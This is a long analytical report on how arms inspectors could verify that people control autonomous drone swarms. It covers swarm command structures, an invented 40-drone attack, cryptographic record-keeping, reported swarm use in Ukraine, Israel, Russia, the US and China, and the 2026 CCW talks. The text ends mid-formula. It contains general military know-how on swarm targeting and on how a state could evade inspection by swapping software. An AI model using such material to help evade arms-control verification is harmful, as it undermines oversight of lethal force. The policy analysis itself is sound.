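# Verifying human control over swarms of autonomous weapons

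## What a weapon swarm is and why human control over it is hard to prove

A weapon swarm is a group of armed uncrewed vehicles, usually drones, that share information and divide tasks among themselves toward a common goal. One person can launch and direct the whole group. Whether that person also decides what the group attacks depends largely on its software, which nobody can see from outside. Armed forces in several countries now use or test such swarms. Many governments want international rules to keep the use of force under human control, meaning that a person can decide on, limit and stop it, with enough information and time to judge. Others need a way to check a state's claim that its people control its swarms in this sense.

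### Swarms, salvos and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) gives much the same description as the common one, though states still dispute its details. The person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Many military drones fall outside the definition because a pilot steers them remotely and decides when to strike. Some autonomous weapons contain no artificial intelligence, since a sensor and a fixed rule are enough to select and attack a target.

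Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, defines a swarm by the communication and coordination among its vehicles. The operator steers the group, or parts of it, and the vehicles coordinate their individual actions among themselves. She prefers the term "proto-swarm" for many weapons that attack at once without coordinating.

*Drone Swarms* (2026), a blog post on the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, makes a similar distinction. A hundred drones flying pre-programmed routes at the same time are a large salvo, but they come much closer to a swarm if they exchange information, redistribute targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. Drones can also follow synchronised plans without exchanging signals, which may look the same from the ground. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which used 117 drones against Russian strategic air bases in June 2025, was not a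 swarm because the coordination came from eighteen months of human planning.

A swarm is not an autonomous weapon if its vehicles coordinate their flight and search but wait for a person's approval before they attack. A single drone can also be an autonomous weapon. Groups that can attack with or without a person's approval are difficult for an inspector to classify.

### How an order reaches the weapons

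Verbruggen distinguishes four command structures, and each leaves a different trail between what the operator ordered and what the weapons did.

Under central control, the operator's order goes to one leader, which gives every other vehicle its task. The leader is therefore the obvious place for an investigator to look for how a target came to be attacked. The United States plans something like this for LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone. In a forthcoming demonstration, one operator will control a leader drone and the others will follow it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Φονικά σμήνη ιπτάμενων ρομπότ*. The weakness of this arrangement is that the group loses its planner if the leader goes down.

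A hierarchy puts layers of command between the operator and the individual drones. The operator tasks the group, the group's leader tasks several sub-leaders, and these task the drones. The instruction gets narrower at each layer, so "clear the valley" becomes "take the eastern road" and then "hit this vehicle". The target can be chosen at any of these layers.

In coordination by consensus, the drones have no leader and divide up tasks by vote or auction. In a simple auction, each drone calculates what it would need to attack a given target, such as distance or fuel. The drones broadcast their figures, and the one with the lowest figure takes the job. Humans supply only the goal and the bidding rules. To reconstruct why one drone hit a particular truck, an investigator would need the messages exchanged among many drones, some of which no longer exist.

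In emergent coordination, each vehicle reacts to the vehicles around it according to simple rules, and the group's behaviour arises from those reactions. The Russian V2U attack drone uses a rule of this kind, but with ranks fixed in advance. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, each V2U has wings of a different colour to mark its place in the queue, and if the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the target. A drone that loses sight of its predecessor may jump the queue and take its followers with it. In a fully emergent swarm, an attack on a particular target may result from the vehicles' rules alone, with no order for it anywhere in the system.

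Armies have good reasons to want leaderless swarms, which need less contact with the operator and have no single point of failure. Both features help where an enemy jams radio links. Verbruggen also finds these swarms less predictable. The structures best suited to a jammed battlefield are therefore the ones in which it is hardest to trace an attack back to an order.

The operator's order may be indirect. Verbruggen lists four ways to influence a swarm: switch between pre-programmed behaviours, change a setting such as the distance between vehicles, take over one vehicle and let the others respond to it, or place virtual beacons that attract or repel. She expected the first, a pre-programmed "playbook", to become the most common method in battle. The US Air Force tried a playbook in February 2021 with four networked bombs in a programme called Golden Horde. According to Project Ploughshares'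 *Autonomous collaborative weapons*, the Air Force's research laboratory called the weapons semi-autonomous because people had set the targets, the rules of engagement and the list of permitted "plays" beforehand. A log from such a system could show which play the operator called and when, but it might not show whether the operator also chose the object that the bomb hit.

### Forty drones and sixty seconds

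In an invented case, one operator sends 40 attack drones to a valley that holds up to 40 targets, such as air-defence vehicles parked under trees. Once the drones have found them, the whole attack has to fit into 60 seconds, before the vehicles drive off or shoot back. From preparation to strike, a person or a computer could make decisions at eight points.

1. Preparation. Somebody defines what counts as a target, draws the borders of the search area and sets a time limit. People make these decisions, but they may be programmers at a factory and not the operator. Verbruggen gives an older example of the contrast. Commanders of the Aegis naval system write a doctrine for each mission, and a person must insert a physical key before a missile can leave. Operators of the Patriot air-defence system choose among modes that its designers programmed.
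2. Launch. The operator gives the command, or the software opens the launcher when its sensors report a match.
3. Search. The drones divide the valley among themselves. Computers do this in any swarm worth the name.
4. Identification. Image software marks 34 objects as air-defence vehicles. The operator can look at the pictures, or the software's labels can stand.
5. Selection. Some of the 34 may be wrecks, decoys or vehicles next to a farmhouse. A person picks which to attack, or a program ranks them and takes the top of the list.
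6. Pairing. A computer assigns drones to targets. This looks like mere logistics, but it fixes the angle and the moment of each strike, and so affects who is standing nearby.
7. Approval. The operator approves each attack, approves all 34 with one keystroke, or has nothing to approve because the software needs no permission. For a full set of 40 targets, separate approvals would leave 1.5 seconds apiece.
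8. Final approach. A bus pulls up beside a target. The operator can call the drone off if the radio link still works; otherwise only the drone's own software can. Suppose also that the defenders shoot one drone down. If another takes over the same target, the earlier approval arguably still covers the attack. If the replacement turns to a 35th vehicle that nobody has looked at, a computer has selected it.

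Three common phrases describe how much control a person has over an attack. With a human *in the loop*, no weapon attacks until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the attack goes ahead unless a person stops it. With a human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks and nobody can intervene in time.

Phrases like "in the loop" are useful but rather coarse. An operator who approves 34 attacks with one keystroke, without opening any of the pictures, is still "in the loop". Whether a human is in the loop can also change during a flight. The same 40 drones might wait for approval while the radio works, then attack without it if jamming or bad weather cuts the link.

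### Why the hardware settles so little

To engineers, "verification" means checking that a machine meets its specification, but in arms control it means gathering and judging information to decide whether a state keeps its obligations. The two are easy to confuse because both apply to the same drones. A swarm can meet its specification and still put a state in breach of a treaty, since it may be specified to attack without human approval. It is clearer to call the engineers' work "testing" and keep "verification" for the arms control meaning.

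Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every target, and inspectors come to examine the 40 drones. The airframes, cameras, warheads, radios and processors will be the same whether or not the drones wait for approval. Finding a radio proves little, because a swarm needs radios to coordinate anyway. The difference could be one line in a settings file that determines whether approval is required, and inspectors cannot count a setting the way they count missiles.

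The LUCAS drone's abilities can change a lot while its airframe stays the same. The United States first used it in combat in the opening salvos of its attack on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. 45eNord.ca's *Le clone de drone Kamikaze Shahed-136 de l'armée américaine* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has since chosen Shield AI's Hivemind software to let the same drone operate in swarms. A photograph of a LUCAS on its launcher would reveal little about which software it carried.

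Reading the software would help only to a limited extent. Verbruggen writes that engineers can check that each vehicle in a swarm meets its specification, but they cannot infer from the individual programs how the group will behave. States also guard this code closely. Two tools from cryptography may help with the secrecy problem.

The first is the hash, a short code that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used formula, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. If anyone alters a single letter of the file, the code changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code or to build a second file with the same code. An inspectorate could therefore keep the hash of a swarm's control software without seeing the software, and later check whether a copy matches. Very short records should include a long random number before hashing, because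 if a record can only read "approved" or "refused", anyone can hash both words and see which code matches.

A digital signature ties a record to the holder of a key. The signing device has a secret key and a mathematically linked public key. It hashes the record and uses the secret key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature was made with the matching secret key and for exactly that record. In the 40-drone case, the operator's console could sign a record of which targets the operator approved and when. If an outsider later changed the time, the signature would no longer match the record.

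But the state owns the console and the secret key, so it could sign a false record. A program can also apply the key without any person having looked at anything. A valid signature therefore shows only that somebody or something used the key on that record.

A hash, likewise, only identifies the software that was present when the hash was computed. If inspectors hash the software on Monday and the crew installs a new version on Tuesday, Monday's hash no longer matches what the drones are running. Armies have honest reasons to update their software, such as a new kind of jamming or a bug, so a treaty could hardly forbid updates. The work can also be quick. Swarm Aero (2026), a US company that makes swarm control software, claims to connect new autonomous vehicles to its system in "hours to days". A crew that wanted to cheat could load an unapproved version for one attack and restore the approved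 one before the next inspection.

The central difficulty is that the hardware that inspectors can examine is the same in both modes, and what differs can change after the inspectors leave.

### Swarms in use and on trial in late 2026

Public evidence of swarms in combat comes mainly from Ukraine, and the groups there are small. The Straits Times reports that Swarmer, a Ukrainian firm, had its first known success in September 2025 with one scout drone and two bombers under a single operator. The operator used the scout to find the target, and the bombers attacked it automatically. The firm says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones.

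Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, dates the first combat use much earlier, to April 2024, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). He says the drones first deploy to an area by themselves. Then either human pilots carry out the attacks by hand, or operators choose the targets and the drones do the rest. In the same report, Danylo Tsvok, who directs the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's AI centre, says drone swarms are "in the test phase", though he and Fink may mean different things by "use".

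The human role is not quite settled either. According to Militarnyi, the operator of Styx, Swarmer's system, defines a mission and a target area. The drones then divide scouting and strike roles among themselves and coordinate parts of the attack without a separate human command for each decision. Fink says a person chooses the targets, while Militarnyi's wording allows for a computer choosing them. Both accounts could be accurate if the product allows both methods, in which case only knowledge of the particular attack would show which one was used.

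In another Ukrainian system, Sine Engineering's Pasika, the operator selects the targets, according to every account. The drones navigate on their own to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until they receive instructions to strike targets the operator has identified. An operator in the National Guard's 11th Brigade told The Straits Times that this had worked well against massed Russian assaults. Ukrainian troops also use group control to carry supplies, and within a month they doubled the amount of cargo delivered, according to *Ціла група дронів одночасно*, a November 2026 report from Texty.org.ua.

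Israel used what The Straits Times calls the first combat drone swarm in Gaza in 2021, to track down groups that were firing rockets, though how the drones communicated remains unclear. *Comment les drones israéliens génèrent des cibles au-dessus de Gaza* (Benjakob, 2026) describes Israel's larger surveillance and strike drones in more detail, drawing on internal army documents obtained by Haaretz. According to the documents, an on-board computer called Server in the Sky runs software that detects and classifies targets, then either tracks them or passes them to a command centre, pilots or troops on the ground. The software also divides surveillance of a sector among several drones. The drones therefore search as a swarm and people receive the targets, but how the drones divide the work does not show how carefully those people judged each target.

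Russia makes larger claims. TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* quotes a Defence Ministry journal on autonomous groups of 20 to 30 Geran-2 drones in February 2026. This is hard to reconcile with Militarnyi's view that Russia's mass attacks show no public sign of such coordination at scale.

American swarms appear so far mostly in trials. LUCAS drones have fought in large numbers, but the swarm version was still to come when Defense Daily's *Shield AI’s AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy* reported plans for a demonstration in autumn 2026 with one operator controlling the group. A Pentagon official spoke only of an "initial step" to integrate and assess the software. US Africa Command has tested nine interceptor drones in a three-by-three formation against incoming drones, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. AFRICOM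 Experimenting With ‘Zone Defense’ Concept For Countering Drones* (2026). In November 2026 the US Army held a live-fire demonstration in Germany that combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missiles, according to Singsit (2026), in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*. The Pentagon is also developing software called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator that would let one operator command a mixed fleet, according to Pentagon statements quoted by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026).

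For some systems, the main source of information is the company that makes them. Swarm Aero says that at a US Navy exercise in 2026 its software let one operator control seven different platforms and score three hits from three live shots. It calls the sequence from sensing to damage assessment "autonomous" but also says that the operator commanded it, so it is unclear who approved the shots. In Israel, FUSE, a company within the arms maker Elbit Systems, presented a line of combat systems in September 2026 that lets one operator direct a swarm of drones and robots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *"Армия роботов" становится реальностью* (2026). The headline of Euronews' *جندي واحد يقود عشرات المسيّرات والروبوتات.. إسرائيل تكشف منظومة حرب جديدة* (2026) refers to dozens of drones and robots.

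The largest figure comes from China, where state television showed a system called Atlas in March 2026. One launch vehicle carries 48 drones, and a single operator can control up to 96, according to Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026). In the test, the system reportedly picked out a command vehicle by itself from three similar-looking targets and launched drones at it. If so, software handled identification and selection, and perhaps the launch as well. But the producers chose what to show of the test, and SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* cautions that everything public about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and state-affiliated experts.

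A research institute of CETC, the state-owned company whose logo appears on the Atlas launch vehicle, has been more cautious. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarises an article in which the institute claims that coordination among drones of one type is mature, including automatic target screening and task allocation. The institute admits weaknesses in recognising small targets against a cluttered background and in combining air, ground and sea vehicles, and it complains of hype in the industry.

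Forty drones under one operator is more than Ukrainian firms say they have tested and less than half of what Chinese television has claimed. In all these cases, the number of drones is much easier to learn than the person's role. Anews similarly observes that public information about autonomous weapons in general often doesn't establish how far people took part in a given attack.

### The law after November 2026

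The main forum for rules on autonomous weapons is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before its Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva in November 2026, a group of governmental experts agreed on what Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls "elements for an instrument". Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations.

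Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Convention works by consensus, so any party can block a result. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews.

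Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Meanwhile, the existing laws of war apply to swarms, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions in attack. No protocol yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so inspectors would have no mandate under one and no agreed wording to check compliance against.

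## Turning "human control" into claims that can be checked

An inspector can check a claim only if some evidence could prove it wrong. "People control our swarms" fails this test, because a state could say it whether its operators study every target or merely press the launch button. A checkable claim has to name the decision a person made and the attacks that decision covered.

### Why "level 3 autonomy" says too little

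If a state tries to be more exact by saying its swarm has "level 3 autonomy", the meaning depends on the scale. On the scale for cars from SAE International, an engineering association, a level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over on request. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a ten-level scale for automation in general. At level 3 on that scale, the computer narrows the options down to a few, and a person chooses among them.

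Even an agreed scale would not solve the problem, because a swarm can be highly automatic in one function and not at all in another. Parasuraman and his co-authors therefore rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the invented attack on the valley, the 40 drones might search and label objects without help while the operator alone picks the targets. A single number would combine functions that matter a lot to an inspector, such as target selection, with ones that hardly matter, such as navigation. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2012 that the department stop using levels of autonomy.

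The number can also go out of date during a flight, if jamming cuts the link and the software then lets the drones attack on their own. The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, covered this case for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. It barred those on uncrewed vehicles from selecting and attacking new targets after losing communications. An inspector could test a rule like that by cutting the link during a trial and watching what the drones do.

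A better claim for the 40 drones might be that no drone attacks a vehicle unless the operator on duty has opened that vehicle's picture and approved the attack, and that any drone that loses its link for five seconds flies home. A single strike without approval would refute this claim, as would a single attack by a drone that had lost its link for that long.

### Four claims about one attack

A state can make four quite different claims about a person's part in a swarm attack.

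| What the state claims | Who picks the objects to attack | What the person knows | How far the approval reaches | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approved each target | A person, one object at a time | The picture and position of that object | That object only | A strike on an object that nobody had approved |
| A person approved a defined group of targets | A person, who fixes the members of the group | Pictures of the members, or of the formation as a whole | The members, and nothing that joins them later | A strike on a non-member, or proof that software chose the members |
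| A person approved a target type, area and period | Software, within limits that a person set | Intelligence about what the area probably holds | Every matching object in the area until time runs out | A strike on another type of object, outside the area or after the deadline |
| A person could only halt the attack | Software | Whatever the display shows during the attack | Nobody approves anything; the attack goes on unless the person acts | Proof that nobody could have halted it in time |

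The image software marked 34 objects in the valley. An operator who approves each target would have to look at all 34 pictures and might accept 30, refusing two wrecks, a decoy and a vehicle beside the farmhouse. A single strike on any of those four, or on the 35th vehicle, which nobody had looked at, would refute the state's claim. The claim would also be hard to meet, because at ten seconds a picture the state would need six operators to review all 34 within the minute.

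The claim also has to state whether the operator approves targets or engagements. If a drone is lost and another takes over its target, the approval of the target still holds, but the attack is a new engagement, by a different weapon and perhaps from a different direction. A claim that the operator approved every engagement would then be false unless the operator had also approved the new one.

Approving a defined group of targets saves time because one decision covers many vehicles, but the claim that a human approved the group can be checked only if its members are fixed. The expert group in Geneva faced this problem when it described what an autonomous weapon is. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record that the experts understood a "specific group of targets" to mean a grouping that the people planning, deciding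 on or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. A category of targets does not qualify if the weapon determines which objects in the category to attack.

The operator in the valley could approve a group by drawing a line around 34 parked vehicles. Approving "all air-defence vehicles in the valley" would be approving a category, even if the valley held only the same 34. A 35th air-defence vehicle that drove in later would belong to the category but not to the group.

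The meaning of "themselves determined" is less clear when software has drawn up the list. If the operator accepts all 34 labels with one keystroke, the state could say that the operator determined the group, and a critic could reply that the software did. The chair's explanation does not resolve this, so a claim of group approval should also include what the operator saw of each member.

The answer affects whether the weapon counts as autonomous, since the experts' description excludes weapons that attack only what people have specifically determined. One draft would also have required people to determine when the weapon engages. In another United Nations transcript, a delegate objects that the critical judgement is complete once a person has chosen the target.

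In den Bosch also stressed that the description depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. The 40 drones would presumably count as autonomous weapons if their software let them choose targets alone, even if the operator approved every target in this attack. An inspector who found this capability would know what kind of weapon it was, but not whether the operator or the software had chosen the targets on a given day.

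An operator who authorizes attacks by target type, area and period approves conditions without seeing the individual objects. For example, the operator might permit up to 40 engagements against air-defence vehicles in a rectangle of two by three kilometres, from 14:00 to 14:20. A 35th vehicle that met these conditions would be a permitted target. A strike at 14:21 or 200 metres outside the rectangle would refute the claim that the swarm stayed within the operator's conditions.

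A strike on the bus would be more ambiguous. The weapon would clearly not have kept to air-defence vehicles, but the operator may well have limited it to them, and the state could call the strike a recognition error. The claim has two parts, that a person set the limits and that the weapon kept to them, and inspectors should record a finding on each.

The person who sets the limits relies on a forecast of what will be in the area, and the forecast becomes less reliable with time. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the valley at random, one every 30 minutes on average. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* minutes is then 1 − e^(−*t*/30). This is about 49 per cent for the 20-minute approval and about 3 per cent for a one-minute approval. A short approval period therefore partly compensates for what the operator can't see.

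If a person can only halt an attack, it goes ahead without their approval unless they intervene. The absence of a halt is poor evidence of control, because the record may look the same whether the operator agreed with every strike or was asleep. Inspectors can refute the claim that a person could have halted the attack only by showing that a halt would not have worked. For example, nobody was at the console, the link was down, or a bus appeared four seconds before impact when the operator needed three seconds to notice it and the command needed two more to reach the drone.

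Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* notes wide agreement that human control should mean more than being able to abort an attack at the last moment. The power to halt an attack makes more sense as an addition to one of the other claims than on its own.

A state should have to choose its claim before the attack. Otherwise it could look at where the drones struck and pick whichever claim still fits. If the 35th vehicle burned, the state could drop its claim of group approval and say that the operator had approved all air-defence vehicles in the valley.

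### What the rules and proposals demand

The most demanding proposal is in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann. They call for positive human control of each engagement, backed by records that investigators could examine later. To satisfy this, an operator would have to approve each target and any replacements for drones that the defenders shot down, so one keystroke for 34 vehicles presumably would not be enough.

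The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) focuses more on the conditions of an attack than on each shot. Its June 2026 advocacy paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, calls for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

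In the expert group's final session, the ICRC's delegate argued that the laws of war do not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). Approving a type of target, an area and a period could meet that standard if the limits were tight enough.

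The ICRC would also restrict targets to military objectives "by nature", such as air-defence vehicles, because these are much less likely to be civilian when the weapon strikes. A farmhouse would be excluded because it becomes a military objective only through its use, for instance if soldiers fire from it. The restriction would also help inspectors, who could recognise the wreck of a missile launcher weeks after a strike but would struggle to establish who was in a farmhouse at the time.

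The expert group's text is harder to match with a claim, partly because its central phrase kept changing. The December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair had moved this phrase from the part on existing law to the part on specific obligations for autonomous weapons. According to Varella (2026) in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, the United States rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations found this wording too weak.

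The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, and In den Bosch presented it a week later. By then the phrase was "control and human judgement", which he described as a requirement to ensure compliance with the international law of armed conflict, according to the automatic transcript of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

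The new word order was a concession to Israel. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate had complained that "human judgment and control", as a single concept, could lead people to read it as ongoing control over the weapon's operation. Greece preferred the older phrase but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Neither version is much use to an inspector by itself, since no photograph or log could show that judgment was absent.

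The measures listed under the phrase are more useful. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from 1 September, sets out what the draft then contained:

- a responsible chain of command that oversees the weapon's use
- limits on what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, on the scale of its use and on how many engagements it may carry out
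- a guarantee that targets and mission parameters stay as they are unless a person alters them
- a way to switch the weapon off or otherwise neutralise it

Some of this was disputed until the end. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked the chair to restore the number of engagements, which one of his revisions had left out. Earlier wording had barred only "significant" changes to mission parameters without human intervention. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair used "material" throughout his draft of 3 September because he found words such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. An inspector would still have to decide whether software makes a material change when it moves the border of the search area by 200 metres.

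The draft had also required autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable, a requirement the ICRC (2026) supported in a working paper before the session. A duty to make weapons traceable would give inspectors a good argument for demanding records. The chair's later summary mentions only a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects can be understood. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

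Delegations also disagreed on whether the measures are binding. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. The ICRC insisted that all of them are required, though the details vary from case to case. Bangladesh warned that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could make essential safeguards optional.

Türkiye put the most detailed permissive reading of the report on record shortly before it was adopted. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, a weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand. Türkiye added that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, a reading that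 would rule out one obvious way of checking those parameters.

On Türkiye's reading, it would be enough for a state to approve a type of target, an area and a period, without approving each target. The ability to halt an attack would probably not be enough alone, because the draft list included limits as well as deactivation, though a state that treats the list as optional might disagree. The November conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument, so the wording may change again.

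The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no fixed level and leaves the US military to decide how much control is enough. It requires weapons to complete engagements within a time frame and area that match the intentions of commanders and operators. If they can't, they must stop or seek further input. This requirement resembles a claim about type, area and period, though the commander's intentions may not be written down. In principle, an American claim could take any of the four forms if the Pentagon judged the level of control appropriate after its own reviews.

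American officials defend this flexibility by arguing that existing law does not require fixed formulas for control and that such formulas could restrict legitimate military capabilities, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). *Command Responsibility* (2021), an article in a US national security law journal, supports a similar view by analogy with ordinary command. Commanders do not directly control each engagement by their troops, and the law holds them responsible based on their broader control over operations. The article proposes defining meaningful human control as whatever control responsible command requires.

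The comparison is reasonable for the commander's duties but less useful to an inspector, because investigators can ask a soldier why he fired. If a drone selected the target, they need other evidence of what the commander had allowed.

### Which kinds of control leave something to measure

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sorts measures of control into three groups. Some limit the weapon, some limit the environment in which people use it, and some concern how people supervise it.

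Limits on the weapon cover the types of target, the area and duration of operation, and the effects of the attack, along with ways to deactivate the weapon. Area, duration and number of engagements are the easiest parts of human control to measure, because inspectors can compare the location of a crater and the time of an explosion with the declared limits. Target type is harder to check, because a burnt-out lorry and a burnt-out radar vehicle may look much alike.

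One strike outside the rectangle shows that the limit failed, but 34 strikes inside it do not show that the software enforces a limit, because the drones may have found all their targets there.

Controls on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart. Armed forces can restrict the weapon to areas without civilians, or use barriers and warnings to keep civilians out. Satellite images and local witnesses may show whether the road through the valley was open that afternoon. But conditions change quickly, and the bus could turn onto the road a minute after the last image. The state can also hardly promise to fence off a valley that its enemy holds.

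Supervisory controls let people monitor the weapon and intervene. Inspectors can count operators and screens, and measure how long the link held and how quickly a halt command reached a drone. They can't tell from these figures what the operator was thinking, and an operator with a perfect link and a clear picture can still approve a target without thinking about it.

The claim that a swarm attacks only certain types of target, within a set area and period, depends mostly on limits on the weapon, so it is relatively easy to compare with what happened on the ground. The claim that a human approves each target depends mostly on supervision. Inspectors could easily refute it with one unapproved strike, but if every strike has an approval, they still have to find out whether the approvals reflected real human judgment.

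### Strict rules and precise rules

Strict rules are usually easier to check but harder to get accepted. Under a rule like Gubrud and Altmann's, an investigator could start by comparing the number of attacks with the number of approvals. If 36 drones attacked and the state can produce approvals for only 34 engagements, at least two attacks broke the rule. This comparison doesn't work for a rule that requires an "appropriate" level of judgement, because the state can always answer that the level was appropriate in the circumstances.

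Some of the objections to strict rules are good. One proposal in September would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to imply constant human control, which contradicts the notion of autonomy. He gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. The forum works by consensus, so a few such objections are enough to remove a paragraph.

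*Command Responsibility* points out that an ambiguous term can help diplomats reach consensus but has little value when somebody has to apply it as a legal obligation. A contract between the AI company OpenAI and the US Department of War illustrates the problem. According to the alleged text quoted by Varella, the company's system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The promise therefore places no restriction on the system where none of these requires human control.

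Inspectors mainly need a rule to be precise, even if it isn't strict. For example, a rule might let software choose among all air-defence vehicles in six square kilometres from 14:00 to 14:20. That is permissive, but a single strike at 14:21 would break it. A state could claim after almost any attack that it had met a very strict rule requiring "meaningful human judgement at every moment".

A treaty could let each state set its own limits but require it to fix them in writing before an operation. This would fit the ICRC's view that every measure is required while the details vary. States would not announce their attack plans in advance, but they could deposit a hash of the written limits and reveal the document later.

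States could abuse this by writing down enormous limits, such as a whole province for a month. Inspectors would then have to report that the state had complied. Other governments would at least learn how little the limits restricted the swarm, and a treaty could add maximum values once states were ready to agree on them.

States may well refuse even the duty to write the limits down. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that human control matters but that states should decide its specific forms and methods, according to the United Nations transcript.

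## Testing whether operators can exercise the control claimed

Even when a state's claim is precise, its operators may not be able to exercise the control it describes. If a state says that its operators look at every target before the drones attack, inspectors can ask for a timed demonstration in peacetime. They first have to distinguish moving the swarm from judging what it should attack, because the two jobs look alike to someone watching the operator. The best-known trials with large swarms mainly tested movement.

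### Four ways to steer a swarm

Verbruggen's four ways of influencing a swarm differ in how far they let a person decide about a particular target.

An operator who chooses a pre-programmed play leaves the details to the software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this on a large scale in its OFFSET programme, which sent mixed groups of small drones and ground robots through mock towns at US Army training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes one team's system, in which the commander picked a behaviour, such as surveying a building, and could then name individual vehicles, name a labelled group or let the software choose. Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, where she works, compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments. The operator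 decides on a target only if the play requires them to specify one, as "attack the vehicle I have marked" does and "clear the valley" doesn't.

Operators can also change parameters. Widening the spacing between drones from 20 to 50 metres doesn't select a target, but some other changes affect what the drones attack. Suppose the software must be 90 per cent confident before it labels something an air-defence vehicle. If the operator lowers that threshold to 70 per cent, the drones may attack more objects, and the operator will have looked at none of them. According to Verbruggen, engineers mostly set parameters during development because the effects are hard to predict.

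Commanding selected members of the swarm gives a person the most direct control over an attack. An operator who takes over one drone and flies it by its camera into a parked vehicle has clearly decided to attack that vehicle. Flying a drone this way requires a link with little delay and continuous updates, and it takes the operator's full attention. The other drones may also react to the one under manual control in ways that lead them to targets nobody has decided to attack.

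The most indirect way to control a swarm is to alter the signals that the drones respond to, such as virtual beacons or simulated predators. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a related method from an OFFSET field test. A user in virtual reality marks regions of interest on a tablet, and each vehicle keeps adjusting its path so that the time the swarm spends in each place matches the markings. The user never has to choose an object, so in an armed swarm, a mark over a car park could draw drones towards everything parked there.

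If a state claims that its operators approve each target, they need to be able to command individual drones or use a preset swarm command in which they specify the target. If the console only lets them place beacons, adjust spacing and give orders such as "clear the valley", the claim can be rejected without a test.

### How many drones, and how many judgements

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage the *fan-out*. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give the usual formula, which goes back to work by Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich in 2003:

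fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

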